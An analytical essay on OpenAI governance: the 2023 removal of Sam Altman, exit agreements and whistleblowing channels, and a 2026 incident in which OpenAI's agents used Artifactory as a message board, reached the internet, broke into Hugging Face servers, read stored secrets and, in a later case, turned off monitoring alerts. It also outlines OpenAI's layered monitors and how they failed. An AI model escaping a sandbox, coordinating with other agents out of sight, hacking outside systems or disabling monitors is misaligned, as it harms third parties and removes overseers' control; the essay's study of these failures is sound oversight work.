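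Murati gave a first-hand account of what appears to be the same episode in a deposition played at the trial. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need DSB review, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She asked Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's. AIChief's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* reports that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. She called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment", which leaves some room for a misunderstanding.

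Murati had also complained to Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) cites a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with him. It described constant panic and shifting priorities, and included a request that he bring his concerns to her directly. She later testified that her criticisms were entirely about management. The directors therefore received some complaints about a difficult boss and a few that suggested nobody could rely on his word about a safety review. The two kinds needed different responses, and the second could be checked against records.

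### Altman's account, the staff letter and the outside review

Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. When the directors told him of their decision, he replied that it was a terrible way to carry it out, and they said it was too late to stop, Lopatto (2026) reports. Under cross-examination, he conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he did not tell the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Most people would have to say the same, so his answer is weak evidence about what he told the directors.

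OpenAI's new board also defended Sam Altman. In May 2024 its members wrote in *The Economist* that they had found him forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact with the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They were describing his conduct after his return, when he had good reason to be careful with directors.

OpenAI's staff had sided with Altman much sooner. Within days of his removal, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where he and Brockman would lead a new subsidiary. They wrote that the way the board removed the two men had jeopardised their work. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

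The letter shows that the directors had lost the staff's support, but it is little evidence for or against the allegations. Sutskever testified that before sending the finished memo, he had shown it to nobody at the company except possibly Murati. Most of the signers were therefore judging the decision without having seen the evidence behind it. The directors had told the public only that Altman was not consistently candid with them.

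Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. He later said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Murati thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and said the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust. Neither took back what they had reported. Murati still stood by her criticisms in 2026, and Sutskever testified that he had learned no facts that changed his view. But Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision.

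Toner's motives are also open to question. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board. By the time she weighed the complaints about Altman, she was in a dispute over her own seat. This is a reason to look for other evidence for her claims. Some exists for the lack of notice about ChatGPT and the missed review in India.

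In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the report itself. According to the summary, the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

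The review's conclusion counts against the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, and Toner rejects that story too. She told the podcast that the directors acted because of a pattern of dishonesty, not out of fear of a technical advance, according to Fortune (2024). Her complaint about safety was that Altman gave the directors wrong information about the company's procedures. A director can lose trust in a chief executive for that reason without believing that any product is unsafe, so her account and the review's conclusion can both be true.

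The summary does not address how many GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved or what the directors heard about the test in India. The firm concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. That means the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, but it does not establish that they were right. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw the review, but said he was too removed from it to judge its integrity.

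### What it would have taken to check

Sutskever waited until he had a board that would listen. He may have been right that an earlier attempt would have failed, since Altman and Brockman were directors themselves. But because he waited, the independent directors received years of grievances in one document, from someone who wanted the chief executive dismissed. Reporting a single discrepancy about a safety review does not require a sympathetic majority, because any director can ask to see the approval without proposing to remove anybody.

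Keeping the memo secret stopped Altman from dissuading the directors before they decided, but it also meant that nobody outside a very small group checked the allegations. Kwon could have confirmed or corrected the section on the DSB, and Altman might have had an innocent explanation for some of the rest. A board with good reason to fear interference can first preserve the documents, then have a lawyer interview witnesses in confidence, and hear from the accused before it decides. The directors followed a shorter process. Sutskever himself called it rushed and blamed their inexperience.

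Sutskever used second-hand material to assemble a pattern from many small incidents, most of which he had not seen himself. But most of the directors' evidence came from Murati, and her dozens of screenshots still amounted to one source. The directors lost her public support when she backed Altman's return. Sutskever said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", and a board should treat a report the same way.

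To investigate, the directors would have needed regular access to the DSB's decisions, including the dates of each approval and release. With those records, they could have checked within minutes whether the committee had approved one enhancement or three, and seen that the test in India had started too early. They also needed to question staff without going through Altman, and to have someone who reported directly to them, such as an outside lawyer or an internal audit team. WilmerHale's review took three months. The old board could have commissioned a similar review before it acted, and put Altman on leave if it feared that he would interfere.

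Along with the review's findings, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Someone could have used such a hotline to tell the directors about the India test sooner, but the directors would still have needed someone to check the tip against the DSB's records.

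## OpenAI's exit agreements and the reporting channels that followed

In April 2024, OpenAI opened the anonymous hotline it had announced after the review of Altman's removal. At that time, people leaving the company were still signing contracts that barred them from criticising it or telling anyone why they were silent.

### What departing staff signed

According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study that draws largely on press reports, anyone who signed OpenAI's exit agreement promised never to criticise the company in public or do anything that might damage its finances or reputation. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. Vested equity already belongs to the employee, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work already done. Losing it appears to have been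 a common consequence of refusing to sign since 2017.

Signers also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so job applicants could not learn about it from former staff. Outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had little to criticise. AIWI cites an estimate from a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed.

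### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on its governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong that he had resigned because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to develop more capable models. He first mentioned the exit agreement on May 11, when he wrote in a comment that he had refused to sign it. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say.

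Refusing to sign gave him only part of that freedom, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him. He could say he distrusted the company but could not freely publish the internal facts behind his distrust.

On May 17 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published an investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known the agreements contained provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and approved them. If Altman's account was accurate, the secrecy had kept him from learning what his company was threatening former staff with, since nobody who signed could complain about it in public.

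OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Even if that is true, the threat of cancellation was enough to get people to sign. The company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. According to AIWI, five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

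In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that its standard severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's. He wrote that the company had been removing them since June 1, would not enforce the old ones, and would let people who had signed them say so. These were the two companies' own decisions, and the law still allowed others to write such contracts. Meta has enforced one against its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams. After she published a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

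### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer. Six of the thirteen did not give their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to agree to four things:

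- Stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of the company.
- Create an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Do not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first request the month before. Its hotline, which a spokesperson cited as evidence that staff could already raise concerns anonymously, did not fully meet the second request. AIWI's *AI Companies* records that the signatories wanted concerns to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Hotline reports go to OpenAI's own staff, who decide whether anyone else should hear of them.

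Companies object most to the fourth request. Executives fear that it would make their companies unmanageable and let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In a statement accompanying its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites the implications of its technology for US national security.

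The objection is a good argument against publishing everything. Almost any fact about an advanced model bears on risk, and a competitor or hostile government could use some of those facts. An employee who turns out to be wrong also cannot take back what they disclosed. But the objection is much weaker when the recipient can keep a secret. A regulator can read the log of a monitor that was off for nine hours without anyone learning how the company trained its model. An employee could even say publicly that the monitor was off without revealing a trade secret.

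In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI tells staff that the law may protect a disclosure to the media in limited circumstances. These include an imminent danger to the public, and cases where the employee has reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. A company could offer the same terms to staff everywhere without having to accept every leak, though it would still have to argue over what counts as imminent.

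AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Good management might explain both, so the study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, but it is evidence against the idea that frequent internal reporting is a sign of a company out of control.

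### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping employees from warning regulators about serious risks. Insiders had said that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that its policy was never meant to bar such disclosures, Transformer reports.

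OpenAI's reply explains what the company meant, but the complaint was about what its contracts led people to believe. An employee who reads that a breach could cost them their equity is unlikely to test how the company interprets the wording. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Any such requests would suggest that staff thought they needed permission, whatever the company had intended. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

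### What the companies have published

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document (OpenAI, 2024). Staff could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline, and the company would tell them the outcome "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee's concern that a launch was unsafe could therefore go to the people planning the launch.

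The January 2026 revision is 13 pages long, gives the compliance team the central role, and creates the separate review for AI safety concerns. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the first version. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, though the company said it had started the revision before receiving them.

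AIWI praised the new time limits. Besides the update within 30 days, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case. But these commitments all appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI sets no deadline and commits only to telling the reporter when the review is over. Yet an engineer who reports, a week before a release, that a monitor has stopped working may need an answer much faster than an employee who reports a false expense claim.

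The 2026 revision also dropped the 2024 version's ban on staff trying to identify someone who had used the hotline anonymously. The new version explains that the company cannot see data that would identify the reporter, but a small team can often guess who knew about a fault without any technical data.

OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but it mentions former employees only in the European appendix. This is a serious omission because OpenAI's best-known whistleblowing dispute concerned people who had left. The policy also offers no appeal. AIWI points out that someone who files a report and disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to take the matter to the board's safety committee.

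Anthropic published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. The company takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, a commercial service. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), these reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised to use monitoring and internal and external reviews to check how well it follows the policy, which AIWI called a first for a frontier AI company.

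Because the scope is narrow, an Anthropic engineer who found a monitor switched off would have to work out whether the scaling rules required the monitor. If they did not, the report would fall under other company policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote.

Outsiders know less about reporting channels at the other large American developers. Google's code of conduct, which applies to employees and its extended workforce, includes reporting channels and a promise not to retaliate, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal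 governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. xAI has published only a statement that employees are protected when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Some of these channels are no longer a matter of choice, since California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous one.

### How the channels compare

The Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies on 29 criteria, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each score runs from 0 to 10, and a company gets 0 where the institute found no information. The table gives some of the scores for five American companies.

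| Point assessed | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people protected, including contractors and former staff | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Investigators with independence, expertise and resources | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
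| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to an independent body or board committee | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and the French company Mistral averaged 0.5, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored nothing.

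Some of the scores are doubtful. OpenAI states in its policy that it can exchange messages with reporters through the hotline while they stay anonymous, so its 0 for two-way contact looks like a mistake. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6. Its 10 for a separate channel for reports about executives looks too generous, because AIWI found no separate process in the policy for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI also got full marks for prompt replies, even though it sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns.

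Google's average is higher than OpenAI's, even though Google has not published a policy, because the institute gave credit for what companies said in a survey. Google's answers may be accurate, but an employee cannot quote a survey answer to a manager as a company rule. Readers could reasonably ignore differences of a few tenths between the top companies and pay more attention to the rows where nearly every company scored 0. Only Google, among the nine companies, got any marks for an appeal.

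The institute also asked a panel of seven experts to grade each company's governance and accountability, a broader category that includes corporate structure and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Meta's written policies earned reasonable scores, but the institute concluded that Meta had undermined them by enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams and suppressing dissent in other ways.

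### Lawyers, compliance staff and internal auditors

Transformer criticised OpenAI's first policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders in general to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint to the government.

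The critics are right that the lawyers serve the company. If a company dismisses the engineer who reported the dead monitor, and the engineer sues, the department that took the report will help to defend the company. The company may also claim attorney-client privilege over what people said during the investigation. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not rule this out in its policy.

A lawyer's client is the company, not the executive who wants to release the model. A competent lawyer will tell the company that concealing a failure can harm it far more than a delay. At Cruise, two lawyers failed to add to a draft crash report that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but another got a false sentence removed from the company's press statement.

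AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It also says that about 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first. If most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so the extra risk of reporting internally, compared with going straight to a regulator, is probably smaller than the first figure suggests. The two figures cover different groups and can't be used to calculate that risk.

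The conflict of interest remains even when reports no longer go to lawyers. At Anthropic, a report that the company broke its scaling rules goes to the officer in charge of them. Meta's planned procedure would send reports to its chief AI officer, who may have approved the project being reported. OpenAI's compliance team may be more independent than its legal team was, but the company has not said who can dismiss the head of compliance or who sets that person's pay, which matter more to the team's independence than the department's name.

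Internal auditors, who check whether a company's controls work as management claims, would be better recipients for many safety reports. The head of audit should report to a committee of independent directors, who would appoint that person, set their pay and have the sole power to dismiss them. The auditors would also need the right to read logs and question staff without permission from the managers concerned.

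An auditor who received the engineer's report could compare the monitor's log with the test report that afternoon and tell the directors that the test report was wrong before anyone used it to approve the release. The auditor could then check whether the same fault had affected earlier tests. An audit team could also routinely check for monitors that had stopped working, rather than wait for someone to find one by chance while investigating a billing error.

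Such a function could also have checked the Deployment Safety Board's approvals on behalf of OpenAI's directors in 2023. Under OpenAI's current policy, the staff who handle a report also decide whether it is serious enough for a board committee. An auditor could give the directors a list of every report, including those staff had closed, so that directors could ask about a case management considered trivial.

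Internal audit also has weaknesses. Auditors are employees and may own shares in the company. They can check whether a monitor was on, but few have the skills to judge whether it would catch a dangerous agent. Directors who do not want bad news can ignore auditors as easily as they can ignore anyone else. Auditors are also much better at checking facts than at settling disagreements about how much risk to accept. A sensible division would have internal audit handle reports that a safeguard or procedure failed, and leave disagreements over risk to the kind of expert review that OpenAI now has. Lawyers would still preserve documents and advise on what the company must disclose, but they would not decide what the directors hear.

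### The figures that AI companies do not publish

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories called on AI companies to publish more about their whistleblowing systems, at two levels of detail. At Level 1, the minimum, a company publishes its full policy, including who and what it covers, how long investigations take, how to appeal and what makes the investigators independent. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs. AIWI suggests including the number of reports received and resolved, their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how many whistleblowers later left the company.

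One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, who would not tell Transformer which one. In AIWI's view, OpenAI has met Level 1, and Anthropic has published part of what Level 1 requires. None of the companies AIWI tracks has reached Level 2. According to AIWI, Anthropic came closest to Level 2 when it informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

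Companies elsewhere commonly publish statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent did so. The institute does not rate Microsoft but names it among large companies that publish annual figures. A total for all of Microsoft would not show how many reports concerned AI safety.

A small company has a fair reason to hesitate before publishing a detailed account of its safety reports, because if it received only two in a year, the details could identify the people who made them. It could combine several years or withhold the details of individual cases. Totals are also easy to misread. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. A company that received forty reports and closed them all may have fixed forty faults, or it may have told each person that the right managers had already made the decision.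 Readers could tell the difference only if the company also published how many reports had led it to repeat a test, repair a safeguard or delay a release.

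## The warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff noticed the company's AI agents behaving dangerously at least three times in 2026 before those agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In late May and late June, OpenAI let the agents' training and testing continue. In early July, it made repairs and resumed testing within two days.

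Most of the public record comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The report gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it describes what employees did only in outline, without naming them or quoting their messages.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep agents away from the company's other systems and, for many tasks, from the internet. Agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let many of them download packages from Artifactory, a commercial product the company ran on its own servers.

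On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later an agent that was missing a different file left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

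Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone noticed this activity before late May. Some of it came to light only months later, when the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. He and other researchers thought this resembled a search for weaknesses, though they saw no evidence that it succeeded, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about his findings. The researchers said the probing went further than OpenAI's report described.

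Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the May hacking a "clear warning sign", but only someone who was looking would have noticed it. If nobody at OpenAI saw it, the monitoring was at fault, and employees had nothing to report yet.

### Late May: an internal team sees the agents

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI's report covers this in a single sentence, which does not identify the team or say what it thought it was seeing, whom it told, or what it did next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, adds only that the broader implications were not yet understood in early July.

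News reports claimed more than that sentence supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* both say OpenAI knew about the escape in late May, but it was one team that knew. The record doesn't show whether that team could itself have stopped the training, or whether it told anyone who could.

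The team may have thought it was seeing ordinary cheating. Agents often cheat during training, and according to OpenAI they mostly do so by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. A researcher used to this might have treated unauthorised internet access as a flaw in a training task that needed patching, and not thought to call the security staff. This is a guess that no published source confirms.

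The failure to report the problem in May mattered because training continued. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11. This model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. The internal research model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face had also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that attempts to probe surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the runs that contributed to this model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. A report in May could therefore have allowed OpenAI to close the hole and changed what the model learned.

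### June 27: an alert, and a decision to carry on

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards in its products, to see the most a model can do. On June 26, agents in this test gained administrator control of Artifactory.

The next day a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

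OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like a normal part of the test. But the agents were supposed to attack only the targets in the test, and the alert came from OpenAI's own research network.

It is also unclear whether the on-call staff had heard about the May observation, or whether they told anyone more senior what they had found. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the next incident still did not know that the message board existed.

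### July 4 to 7: a partial diagnosis

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Incident responders investigated after an alert the next day and found an unauthorised account, altered settings and other evidence that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

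The repair of the software flaw was quick and fairly thorough, but the people in charge did not know that agents had been reaching the internet for nearly six weeks and pooling what they learned. Rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board only as a side effect. Early on July 8 the agents were back on the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

### July 11 to 20: the break-in and its discovery

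Agents that were stuck on ExploitGym tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sold. Within 13 hours, they went from initial access to one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access in several.

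OpenAI did not notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

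On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion, and it told the public the next day.

### What a fuller response would have needed

| Sign | Who learned of it, as far as the record shows | What a fuller response would have needed |
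|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents on the internet and messaging one another | An unnamed internal team; the record is silent on anyone else | A report to the security team, a search for similar cases, and a pause in training until the agents were contained |
| June 27: scanning inside the research network | Responders and on-call staff; the record is silent on anyone above them | A halt until someone established how far the agents had gone, and a check for new administrator accounts |
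| July 4–5: outage and evidence of a takeover | Incident responders, the leaders in charge of the response, and JFrog | A reading of the agents' messages, a question to other teams about what they had seen, and a new test of the sandbox before restarting |
| July 19: unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Security staff, then executives and Hugging Face | An immediate halt, and a comparison with the intrusion Hugging Face had announced three days earlier |

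Several of these steps would have taken little effort. Agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on the evening before the June 27 alert, so checking the account list would have shown that agents had taken over the service. On July 5 responders kept a copy of Artifactory's storage, which should have included the messages. If the leaders of the July response had asked whether anyone had seen agents do this before, at least two groups inside OpenAI could have answered yes.

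Halting the tests in June would not have been enough by itself. The agents got round the July repairs in only about a day, so they might have got round a quick repair in June too. OpenAI would have had to keep the tests halted until it rethought how it isolated its agents, which is roughly what it did after July 20, when it cut agents off from Artifactory altogether.

### Two employees' emails about monitoring

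The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

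The Times reported that OpenAI executives answered the employees and overruled them, though it wrote in the headline that OpenAI ignored them. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had seen messages from the exchange but did not say which executives had replied.

No published source connects these emails with what the internal team saw in late May. The employees wrote about a general weakness, possibly before any agent had reached the internet, whereas the team saw specific agents break specific rules. An executive would not have learned from the emails that the message board existed.

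Later events suggest that the employees were right about the weakness. OpenAI said that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research workloads such as training and tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) had not been active in the tests where the incident began.

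An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said the company recognised a need to move faster and had slowed some AI development. These statements do not explain what happened to the two employees' emails. The reported reply addressed the release schedule but not whether anyone was watching the tests.

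### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI found that unusual behaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. In August it announced it would centralise its response. A new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who has authority to pause or end the work. The behaviours include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the internal team saw in late May. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors flag.

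OpenAI's wider monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Perhaps the most useful change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. If the new rule had applied to the July 19 alert, the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

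OpenAI described the expanded monitoring in a post on October 29. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a layered system. Simple classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent then reconstructs any case that still looks suspicious. Training runs for the most advanced models go straight to the reviewer, without the classifiers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all of those runs and all tests of its most advanced models.

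OpenAI tested its monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of this test. OpenAI had also tuned the monitors during its investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that they would catch something new.

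The replay also leaves out whether the person who receives a warning would stop the work, and an earlier warning helps only if they do. That step failed in June. OpenAI received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach, far more than 30 hours, and people decided to carry on.

A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models. But according to the Times, a later review found other, undetected cases of unauthorised internet access. In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

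### Robinson's case against trial and error

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the rules it uses to manage severe risks), and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. Nobody has reported a link between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

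Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that they are growing as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports.

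A spokesperson answered that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done so since July; in September, for example, it decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. But its staff let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27, and the company restarted its cyber tests on July 7 without understanding what had happened in them.

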